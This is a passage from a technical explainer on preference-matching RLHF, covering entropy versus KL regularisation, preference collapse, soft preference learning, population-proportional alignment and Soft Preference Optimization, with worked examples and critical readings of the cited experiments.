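$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{w(y)^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} w(y')^{1/\alpha}}$$

For the running example, the rounded results are as follows.

| Entropy coefficient | A | B | C |
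|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| α = 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| α = 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Only $\alpha = 1$ reproduces the shares. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ squares them before renormalising, which favours A, while setting $\alpha = 2$ takes their square roots, which makes them more even.

The value $\alpha = 1$ has this property only when each reward is the logarithm of a strength. Developers often rescale a reward model's output to keep training stable. If they halve every reward, the matching value of $\alpha$ becomes 0.5.

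The result also holds only if Plackett-Luce describes first choices, which a good fit to pairs doesn't guarantee. The rater in the first section who eliminates the worst response first makes exactly the pairwise choices that strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 predict, yet ranks A first 53.3 per cent of the time. A policy trained on this rater's pairs with $\alpha = 1$ would produce A only 50 per cent of the time.

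### What the KL penalty does to the shares

Most developers penalise KL divergence from a reference model instead of rewarding entropy. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range of the penalty's weight, $\beta$, at 0.01 to 0.1. If the reference model is uniform, $\beta$ has the same effect as $\alpha$, so the best policy raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100. The 10th power gave A 99.4 per cent in the previous section. In the paper's example, 80 per cent of people prefer one of two responses, and the best policy gives that response 99.9999 per cent of the time.

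If the reference model isn't uniform, its probabilities also affect the best policy. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Multiplying these by the strengths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.10, 0.06 and 0.12, which normalise to a best policy of 0.36, 0.21 and 0.43. C is now the most common response, although only one rater in five ranks it first.

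In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme version of this "preference collapse", where the minority's preference has practically no effect on the trained model even if the reward model represents it perfectly. With $\beta = 1$, the odds between two responses under the best policy are the reference model's odds times the reward model's odds, so the reward has little effect when the reference odds are extreme. Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model often gave one of the two nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

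They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, because every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. Suppose A is 40 tokens longer than B, each extra token has a probability of 0.8, and the two are otherwise equally likely. B is then about 7,500 times as likely as A under the reference model. If raters prefer A by 5 to 3, B is still about 4,500 times as likely as A under the best policy.

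### Why the extra term has to be entropy

Xiao and colleagues also worked out which extra terms would preserve the shares. They add some function $R$ of a response's probability to its reward, so that for responses $1, \dots, K$ the developer maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i\,\bigl(r_i + R(\pi_i)\bigr) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i = 1$$

At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one response to another must bring no gain. The derivative with respect to each $\pi_i$ therefore has the same value for every response:

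$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{constant}$$

The policy should also match the shares, $\pi_i = \exp(r_i)/\sum_j \exp(r_j)$, which means that $r_i$ equals $\log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this for $r_i$ removes the reward from the equation. Since the result has to hold for any set of shares, $\pi_i$ can be treated as a variable, and differentiating gives

$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0$$

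The first two terms are the second derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating twice and dividing by $\pi$ gives every solution:

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The two constants do not affect the best policy. The average of $C_1$ over the policy is $C_1$, and the average of $C_2/\pi$ is $K C_2$, whatever the probabilities are. The remaining term, $-\log \pi$, averages to the entropy, with a coefficient of 1.

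Xiao and colleagues prove the result in both directions, assuming that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. They then let $R$ differ from response to response, which brings the KL penalty within the theorem's scope. That penalty contains the term $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, which varies between responses unless the reference model is uniform, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition. Measuring distance from the reference model with another f-divergence instead of KL doesn't remove the bias either.

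The theorem concerns only the choice of a single best response. Xiao and colleagues mention the Plackett-Luce formula for whole rankings but don't use it, and they train their reward model on pairs. Using rankings would change how a developer estimates the rewards but not how they derive a matching policy from those rewards.

### Matching preferences in real text

The entropy objective can produce gibberish when applied directly to a language model. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model's text is and is usually low for fluent writing. Xiao and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 7 for OPT-1.3B after ordinary KL training and 2,344 after training with the entropy term. For Llama-2-7B the difference was much smaller, 5.48 against 7.15.

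They suggest that the large number of possible texts causes this. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. Even if one good answer had a reward 50 points higher than every meaningless text, its strength would be only about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times that of each one, and the meaningless texts would together have almost all of the probability.

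Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses that the reference model finds reasonably likely. With a threshold $m$, the extra term is

$$R(\pi) = \begin{cases} -\log \pi(y \mid x) & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \ge m \\[4pt] -\log \dfrac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) < m \end{cases}$$

For responses above the threshold, the best policy is proportional to $\exp(r)$, so the ratios between their probabilities match the ratios between their first-place shares. For responses below it, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r)$, as with an ordinary KL penalty. In the earlier example, A, B and C had reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If $m = 0.1$ and we add a meaningless response with a reference probability of one in a million, the new policy gives A, B and C probabilities of almost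 exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and hardly ever produces the meaningless response.

To test this conditional variant, the researchers sampled two responses to each prompt and compared the trained model's odds between them with the reward model's. They report the average KL divergence between the two models' odds, which is zero for a perfect match. The table shows the best threshold for each setting.

| Model and β | Divergence, KL training | Divergence, conditional variant | Average length in tokens |
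|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 108 → 254 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 131 → 256 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 89 → 241 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 110 → 229 |

The paper's headline improvements of 29 and 41 per cent come from the first and last rows. Other settings improved less, such as Llama-2-7B with $\beta = 0.1$, which improved by 13 per cent. The experiments divide the rewards by $\beta$, so the target changes with $\beta$ and only figures in the same row are comparable.

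The mismatch is still large even with the improved scores. A model would score 2.23 if it always gave a response to which the reward model assigns a probability of 11 per cent, and 1.57 if that probability were 21 per cent. The responses also became roughly twice as long or more. This may be a side effect of the entropy term, since a longer text has a lower probability and therefore a higher $-\log \pi$.

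The thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, but at most three complete responses can each have a reference probability of 0.3 or more, so the experiments presumably applied the threshold to single tokens. If so, the theorem about complete responses doesn't directly cover the experiments. Both models are also several generations old, and the test measures agreement with a reward model, not with people.

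### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model for all responses but give it a weight of its own. The KL divergence is a difference between two quantities:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{-\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}_{\text{cross-entropy } H(\pi,\, \pi_{\text{ref}})} - H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy is high when the policy gives responses that the reference model finds unlikely. An ordinary KL penalty uses $\beta$ both for discouraging such responses and for encouraging variety. Slocum and colleagues separate the two in a method they call soft preference learning, which maximises

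$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Collecting terms as before gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, \exp(r(x,y)/\alpha)$$

This is the usual KL formula when $\alpha = \beta$ and the entropy formula when $\beta = 0$. The table uses the reference probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| α | β | A | B | C |
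|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.913 | 0.071 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.489 | 0.293 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.357 | 0.214 | 0.429 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |

The third row comes close to the first-place shares while keeping a slight pull towards the reference model. No single KL coefficient can do this here, because a small one exaggerates A's lead and a large one raises C's share by pulling too strongly towards the reference model.

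Most of the paper deals with two responses at a time, but a proposition in its appendix covers longer lists. If the population's preferences follow Plackett-Luce, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\, w^{1/\alpha}$, where $w$ is the proportion of people who like a response best. With more than two responses, as noted in the proof, preferences can be intransitive, and then no Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly. The proposition excludes this case by assuming Plackett-Luce, so it doesn't establish what the policy would do with a majority cycle.

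Slocum and colleagues train on pairs and give no loss for rankings, but adding one would be simple. In their formula, the reward equals $\alpha \log \pi - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ plus a term that cancels, as $Z(x)$ did for DPO. The remaining expression could therefore replace the implicit reward $h$ in the full-ranking loss or the top-choice loss.

The researchers tested soft preference learning on Mistral-7B, fixing $\beta$ at 0.1 and raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1.1. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the answers more varied but eventually worse, and the best results came from values between ordinary DPO and full matching. The usual alternative is to train with DPO and raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution over each next token separately. Soft preference learning flattens the distribution over whole responses, so the most probable response stays the most probable.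 Given a prompt for a two-sentence story about a doctor, the DPO model produced strings of non-words at a temperature of 1.4, while the model trained with soft preference learning varied the characters with much less damage to the writing.

Variety also helped with mathematics when the model had many attempts. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, soft preference learning with 128 attempts did 10 per cent better than DPO and 4 per cent better than DPO at a raised temperature. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely answer helps.

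### Near-duplicates and responses nobody ranked

Matching first-place shares is not fully well defined, because a response's share depends on which other responses are in the list. Rankings of A, B and C fix only the ratios between their probabilities. A policy that produces them with probabilities 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002 matches these rankings as well as one that uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first policy gives the other 99 per cent of its probability to responses that no rater has seen, for which the developer has to rely on the reward model's estimates.

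Near-duplicates cause a more serious problem. Suppose half of the raters want an answer of type A and half want an answer of type B. The candidates are two interchangeable paraphrases of the type A answer, A1 and A2, and a single type B answer, B. The first half of the raters rank B last and the second half rank it first. Within each half, A1 is ranked above A2 as often as below it. Every pair of responses is therefore tied at 50 per cent. Fitting Plackett-Luce strengths to these judgements and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives a different policy for each loss.

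| Training data and loss | A1 | A2 | B | Type A in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, Bradley-Terry | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Rankings, full-ranking loss | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Rankings, top-choice loss | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The fit to pairs gives type A two thirds of the probability, although only half of the people want it. Fitting the whole ranking raises A's share even further. When B loses first place to one paraphrase, it also loses second place to the other, but when B wins, the second stage compares only the two paraphrases and adds no evidence for B. The top-choice loss recovers the correct shares for this list, but its fitted strengths are wrong for a list containing only B and A1. They imply that B wins two times out of three, whereas the true rate is one in two.

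The reference model can limit the effect of paraphrases on the shares. Suppose one response splits into $n$ equally good paraphrases that divide its reference probability equally. In the formula with separate weights, their combined weight is $n^{1-\beta/\alpha}$ times the original. This factor is 1 when $\alpha = \beta$, so the number of paraphrases has no effect under an ordinary KL penalty. When $\beta = 0$, the factor is $n$. In the example, suppose the reference probabilities of A1, A2 and B are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The fit to pairs then gives type A a share of exactly half with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, but 65 per cent with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering $\beta$ below $\alpha$ to reduce the reference model's distortion of the shares therefore makes them depend more on the number of phrasings.

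### Shares that pairs cannot reveal

Without the Plackett-Luce assumption, pairwise comparisons don't determine first-place shares. If half of a population ranks A, B, C and the other half ranks C, B, A, every pair is tied and nobody puts B first. Every pair is also tied if all six rankings are equally common, but then B comes first for a third of the population.

Pairs do limit what the shares can be. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start from the fact that everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each of the others. Its first-place share therefore can't exceed its smallest pairwise win rate:

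$$w_i \le u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j)$$

In the running example, A's smallest win rate is 0.625, against B. B's is 0.375 and C's is 0.286, both against A. The true first-place shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are all below these limits. The method, population-proportional alignment, then makes each response's probability proportional to its limit, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.486, 0.292 and 0.222. Kim and colleagues prove that every response gets a probability of at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ times its first-place share, or 78 per cent of that share in this example. A developer can compute this fraction without knowing the shares or which group each rater belongs to.

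The guarantee does not require Plackett-Luce, but it can be weak. In the population where nobody puts B first, all three limits are 0.5, so B still gets a third of the probability. The same happens with A1, A2 and B, where type A again gets two thirds. For lists of $M$ responses, no method that uses only pairs can guarantee every response more than $2/M$ of its share. A developer with full rankings can count first places directly.

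Proportional shares also conflict with Condorcet consistency, which requires a rule to always choose a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. In the running example that response is A, so B and C would get nothing. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy both requirements and offer an adjustable compromise, which multiplies each $u_i$ by an exponential factor that favours larger limits.

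The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The proportional policy beat a random choice of film in 60 per cent of comparisons and gave every film at least 49 per cent of its first-place share. Always choosing the film with the highest fitted reward won 78 per cent of comparisons but gave some people's favourites no chance of being chosen. The researchers also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to reflect different preferences in writing style. The proportional version gave each style at least 50 per cent of its share, compared with 38 per cent for DPO. For preferences about the expertise level of an answer, the figures were 14 and 13 per cent. An AI annotator classified the answers in both language-model tests, which added noise.

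### Questions of taste and questions of fact

If people disagree about which film to watch, a model that recommends each film in proportion to the share of people who prefer it treats them fairly. The case for matching is much weaker when a question has a correct answer. If 20 per cent of raters prefer an answer with the wrong date for a battle, a matching policy will give the wrong date one time in five. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference model, sharpening would reduce the error to about one in a million answers, but the same sharpening also suppresses minority opinions.

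Xiao and colleagues accept this limit and ask for matching only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or preference. Slocum and colleagues think noise may explain why quality fell at large $\alpha$ in their experiments. Raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in one of their datasets, and much of this may have been random error. If so, concentrating on the majority's choice averages out the errors, as a vote does. A single $\alpha$ can't suit both prompts where raters' tastes differ and prompts where some raters are mistaken, and we can't tell from the rankings alone which kind a prompt is.

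### Over-optimisation without a reference model

Entropy may also be a poor safeguard against errors in the reward model. Over-optimisation happens when a policy learns to produce responses that score well with the reward model but are actually worse. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested whether an entropy term could prevent this in online training, where the reward model scores new responses from the policy as it trains. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and an AI judge compared the results with reference summaries. Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy term by the length of the response to stop the models from raising it simply by writing more, so their objective differs slightly from the one that matches first-place shares.

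At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which worked well with a KL penalty, every model with the entropy term over-optimised. At $10^{-7}$, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The smallest did about as well without the entropy term, so the lower learning rate seems to be responsible. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised with every entropy coefficient tried, even at $5 \times 10^{-8}$, and never beat its starting model.

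The likely reason is that the KL penalty grows when the policy starts giving responses that the reference model finds very unlikely, which pulls the policy back. The entropy term contains no reference model, so it rewards responses that are improbable under the policy, whether they are sensible or strange. Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign of the term so that it penalised entropy. This prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They ran each setting only once, on one task and with one family of older models, and describe the link between entropy and over-optimisation as a correlation. Their result also concerns entropy on its own, whereas the conditional variant and soft preference learning both keep some pull towards the reference model.

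Training on a fixed set of comparisons appears to be safer. Under the entropy formula, the reward equals $\alpha \log \pi$ plus a constant for each prompt, and substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives a pairwise loss with no reference model. Çağatan and Akgün show that adding length normalisation and a required margin between winner and loser turns this loss into SimPO, an established method that performs well on fixed datasets. They suggest that the data and the margin limit how far the policy can move.

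The accuracy of the reward also matters. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same entropy-regularised policy to plan delivery routes and factory schedules. The length of a route can be calculated exactly, so an unusual solution that scores well is a good one. The reward for a language model's response is only an estimate, and it is least reliable for unusual responses.

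## Soft Preference Optimization: from pairs to best-of-n to rankings

Preference-matching RLHF controls variety through an entropy term that the developer adds to the reward. Soft Preference Optimization (SPO) has no separate reward model and instead puts the entropy coefficient $\alpha$ inside the preference loss. *Soft Preference Optimization* (Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Schuurmans, 2026) defines this loss for pairs, then for lists in which the rater marks only the best response, and then for complete rankings. The results below come from the paper's 2024 preprint. SPO is a different method from the similarly named soft preference learning of Slocum and colleagues.

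### Preferences implied by the policy

Suppose a policy has produced one of two responses, $y_1$ or $y_2$. The chance that it was $y_1$ is

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x) + \pi(y_2 \mid x)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's probabilities in place of strengths. SPO treats the fraction as the policy's own preference and trains it to agree with the raters'. Before comparing the two, it raises each probability to the power $\alpha$. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the loss is

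$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)^\alpha}{\pi(y_w \mid x)^\alpha + \pi(y_l \mid x)^\alpha}$$

In the running example, raters prefer A to B by 5 to 3. With $\alpha = 1$, the policy matches this preference when it produces A and B in the ratio 5 to 3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss uses the square roots of the policy's probabilities, so the policy has to produce A and B in the ratio 25 to 9.

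If the rater picks a winner $y_w$ from $n$ responses, the denominator covers the whole list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\pi(y_j \mid x)^\alpha}$$

For a complete ranking, with the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss adds up one such term for each stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{\pi(y_k \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{j=k}^{n}\pi(y_j \mid x)^\alpha}$$

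The general versions also multiply each term by a positive weight $\mu$, which is 1 here.

These are closely related to S-DPO and ranked DPO. With a uniform reference model and $\beta = \alpha$, the ranked SPO loss is the full-ranking DPO loss divided by $\alpha$. When the reference model isn't uniform, the two losses can push the policy in opposite directions. Suppose the policy produces A and C equally often, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and $\beta = 1$. DPO divides the policy's probabilities by the reference model's, so the policy's implied preference for A over C is 75 per cent. Raters prefer A to C 71 per cent of the time, so DPO lowers A's probability relative to C's. Under SPO with $\alpha = 1$, the implied preference is only 50 per cent, so SPO raises A's probability relative to C's.

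### Where the losses reach their minimum

Sharifnassab and colleagues prove that all three losses lead to the same policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\alpha)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(r(x,y')/\alpha)}$$

This is softmax$(r/\alpha)$, the optimum of reward plus entropy, which reproduces the first-place shares when $\alpha = 1$. Theorem 1 covers pairs, Theorem 3 covers best-of-$n$ data and Theorem 4 covers rankings. They share three conditions:

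- Training can set the probability of every response to every prompt freely (the "tabular" case).
- The data have full support, meaning that every possible list can occur with every possible outcome.
- The raters' choices are consistent with a reward function. For pairs this means Bradley-Terry and for rankings Plackett-Luce. For best-of-$n$ data, each response must win with probability proportional to $\exp(r)$.

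A short argument shows why the optimum is the same. Let $p_i$ be the probability that raters choose response $i$ from a list, and let $q_i$ be the probability that the loss derives from the policy, $\pi_i^\alpha / \sum_j \pi_j^\alpha$. Averaged over many raters, the best-of-$n$ loss is

$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i \log q_i = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Bigl[H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\Bigr]$$

The divergence is the only term that depends on the policy, and it is zero exactly when $q = p$. Then $\pi_i^\alpha$ is proportional to $\exp(r_i)$, so $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\exp(r_i/\alpha)$. A single list fixes only the ratios between the probabilities of its own responses. With full support, overlapping lists fix the ratios between all responses, so only one policy is possible.

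Pairwise comparison is best-of-$n$ with $n = 2$. A ranking is a sequence of choices, each made from the responses that remain, and under Plackett-Luce the probability of choosing a response is still proportional to $\exp(r)$. The same policy therefore minimises the loss at every stage, and so also minimises the sum of those losses.

The table checks this for the best-of-3 loss on the running example with $\alpha = 0.5$.

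| Policy for A, B, C | Implied choice probabilities | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 2.059 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | 2.093 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.197 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 | 2.660 |

The top row, softmax$(r/0.5)$, has the lowest loss, and its implied choice probabilities equal the raters' shares. It also satisfies the second stage of the ranking loss, because once A is ranked first, the square roots of the probabilities of B and C are in the ratio 3 to 2, as Plackett-Luce requires.

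The published proof instead shows that a small step down the gradient always brings the policy closer, in Euclidean distance, to softmax$(r/\alpha)$. Unlike the short argument, it covers the case where the weight $\mu$ depends on the current policy. SPO ignores that dependence when it computes gradients, so in that case training no longer descends a single fixed loss.

No language model meets the first two conditions, because a model's responses share parameters and no dataset contains every list of possible texts. The theorems identify the policy that minimizes the loss, but they do not guarantee how close a real training run will get to it.

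### What the weights can change

The weights let a developer emphasise some lists or some stages of a ranking. For example, setting every weight after the first stage to zero turns the ranking loss into the best-of-$n$ loss. When the Plackett-Luce model holds, the optimum is the same for any positive weights, because the same policy minimises every term.

The weight must be symmetric, so it can depend on which responses are in the list but not on their order. Doubling the weight of every list that A wins would have the same effect as doubling A's wins, changing the shares from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 67, 20 and 13.

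If the model fails, different terms favour different policies and the weights decide the compromise. In the previous section's example of near-duplicates, half of the raters want type A (paraphrases A1 and A2) and half want B. With $\alpha = 1$, the ranked SPO loss gives these optima:

| Weight of the second stage relative to the first | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
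| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Sharifnassab and colleagues tried both equal stage weights and weights that halve from one stage to the next. For this population, that choice would change B's probability from 28 to 37 per cent. If the results depend heavily on the weights, a developer therefore has some evidence that the rankings don't follow Plackett-Luce, although limited data and imperfect training could also be responsible.

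### A penalty on fresh samples

Rankings don't constrain the texts that no rater has seen, so SPO adds a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, which it estimates on new responses from the policy being trained:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

DPO also starts from a KL penalty, but its final loss uses only the responses in the dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show how this can fail. In their example, the reference model gives positive probability to responses A and B and none to C. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by 0.01. Their probabilities are then 90.5 per cent of what they should be, and C gets the remaining 9.5 per cent. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for A and B, so it doesn't change,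 but the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

A real language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so its divergence is finite, but it can be very large. Song and colleagues prove that DPO comes close to the optimum if the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has a modest upper limit for every policy and every response. Reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model needs this limit only for policies near the reference model, because a penalty on fresh samples keeps the policy there.

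They also tested the idea with their own method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which is ordinary DPO plus a KL penalty on unlabelled samples from the current policy. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, used GPT-4 as the judge, and averaged the results over three runs. The figures in brackets are standard deviations.

| Model and method | Win rate, % | KL divergence from the reference |
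|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 42.2 (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO | 46.4 (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 44.4 (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO | 50.5 (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

The divergence fell by 40 per cent for the smaller model and 29 per cent for the larger one, and the summaries improved. HyPO still had lower win rates than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The benefit was smaller for the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO lowered its score on the MT-Bench benchmark from 8.10 to 7.75, and HyPO only brought it back to 8.09.

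Sharifnassab and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty within SPO, using Llama-2-7B and pairs labelled by GPT-4. With the penalty on fresh samples and equal weights, the trained model won 60.8 per cent of comparisons with the starting model. With KL penalties estimated on the dataset's responses, it won 59.7 or 59.9 per cent, depending on the estimate. Rewarding a high probability for the winning response, a common substitute for a KL penalty, gave only 54.1 per cent. Using a KL penalty rather than this substitute therefore mattered more than where the samples came from. Fresh samples had an advantage of about one point, but with only a single figure for each method, this is much weaker evidence than HyPO's repeated runs.

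### The cost of fresh samples

Sharifnassab and colleagues say SPO's main limitation is that a language model generates text token by token, which is much slower than computing the probability of existing text. To save time, they generate new samples only occasionally. In their experiment with rankings, each training step used 128 stories from the dataset, in 32 lists of four, while the policy generated 32 new stories every eight steps, an average of four per step.

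Sharifnassab and colleagues also reduce the noise in the penalty by computing the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled story and adding up the results. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proves that this estimate is unbiased and varies no more than the usual one, which uses only the sampled tokens. The extra computation doesn't change the order of the running time. They nevertheless acknowledge a bias in their penalty. One likely source is the use of old samples, because the policy has changed since they were generated. Another is that the gradient of the token-level terms leaves out how changing the policy alters the texts it samples.

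Iterative DPO, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes among the hybrid methods, collects new preferences on the current policy's responses before each round of training. It therefore needs new labels as well as new responses, while SPO and HyPO need only the responses.

The penalty also has a theoretical drawback, because it moves the optimum away from softmax$(r/\alpha)$. The table shows the effect on the running example for the best-of-3 loss with $\alpha = 1$ and a reference model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

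| KL coefficient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.297 | 0.229 |
| β = 1 | 0.344 | 0.258 | 0.398 |

A small penalty does little damage here, but C becomes the most common response when $\beta = 1$, as it did under the ordinary KL penalty. The weights now matter even when Plackett-Luce holds, since doubling every $\mu$ has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Theorems 1, 3 and 4 describe the preference loss alone, so they don't cover the combined loss used in the experiments.

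### Four stories at a time

Public datasets of rankings were scarce, so Sharifnassab and colleagues made their own. They used a 110-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of stories for three- and four-year-olds, and wanted to make its stories suit older readers. The model generated 100,000 stories, which the researchers grouped into 25,000 lists of four. GPT-4o then ranked the stories in each list by how well they would suit a high school newspaper, taking account of coherence, writing quality and interest.

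GPT-4o ranked every list twice, with the stories shown in the opposite order the second time. The researchers kept only the lists that got the same ranking both times, about 5,000 of the 25,000. They made the best-of-4 dataset from the same lists by deleting the order of the three losers.

The comparison model was the same small model after fine-tuning on the top-ranked stories. GPT-4o judged each trained model against it on 1,000 pairs of stories after every 1,000 training steps, and the researchers reported each method's highest win rate.

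| Training method | Full rankings, % | Only the best response labelled, % |
|---|---|---|
| SPO | 68.5 | 70.5 |
| SPO with equal weights | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| Ranked DPO | 67.0 | not applicable |
| S-DPO | 55.1 | 66.0 |

SPO came first with both kinds of data, but its lead over ranked DPO is so small that it is only weak evidence that SPO is better. Each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.5 points from the choice of story pairs, so the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 2 points, excluding variation between training runs. When only the best response was labelled, SPO led S-DPO by 4.5 points, which is more convincing but still modest.

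Reporting the peak also favours the method tried with more settings. The researchers tried three values of $\beta$ for each DPO baseline. For SPO on rankings, they combined two values of $\beta$ with several weightings, giving at least six settings. A method's best score tends to rise with the number of settings, even if no setting is really better than the others.

When trained on rankings, S-DPO and ranked DPO finished 12 points apart, far more than the sampling error, although they should have been minimising the same quantity. The researchers trained S-DPO with the first, second and third stories each in turn as the winner and all lower-ranked stories as losers, and those three losses add up to the full-ranking DPO loss. The loss therefore can't explain the gap, but the cause could be how the code grouped the examples into batches or how long each model trained. If such details can change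 the result by 12 points, a 1.5-point gap between two different losses is very weak evidence that one loss is better.

The experiment also doesn't test whether SPO reproduces first-place shares. It used $\alpha = 0.001$, which raises the shares to the thousandth power, so the preference loss pushes the policy towards always giving the best response. Any variety that survived came from the KL penalty or from incomplete training, and win rates don't measure variety.

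In practice, such a small $\alpha$ keeps the policy's implied odds from becoming extreme. If two stories differ by 50 in log-probability, the odds between them are about $5 \times 10^{21}$ to 1 with $\alpha = 1$, but only 1.05 to 1 with $\alpha = 0.001$. With $\alpha = 1$, matching shares would require the log-probabilities of whole stories to agree to within a fraction of a unit, which would be hard for a small model trained on 5,000 lists.

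### Why the full rankings did not win

SPO scored two points lower with full rankings than with only the winner labelled (best-of-4), although full rankings contain strictly more information. This difference could easily be chance. Unequal weights improved the best-of-4 result but not the ranking result, and with equal weights in both, full rankings scored 68.5 and best-of-4 scored 67.8. The safest conclusion is that the extra labels made no detectable difference.

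Economists have long had the same problem with the Plackett-Luce model, which they use to estimate what people value in a product. They call it the rank-ordered or exploded logit (the manual for Stata's *cmrologit* command lists all three names). Their estimates often shrink towards zero as they add lower ranks to the data. The usual explanation is that people take less care when ranking options they don't want.

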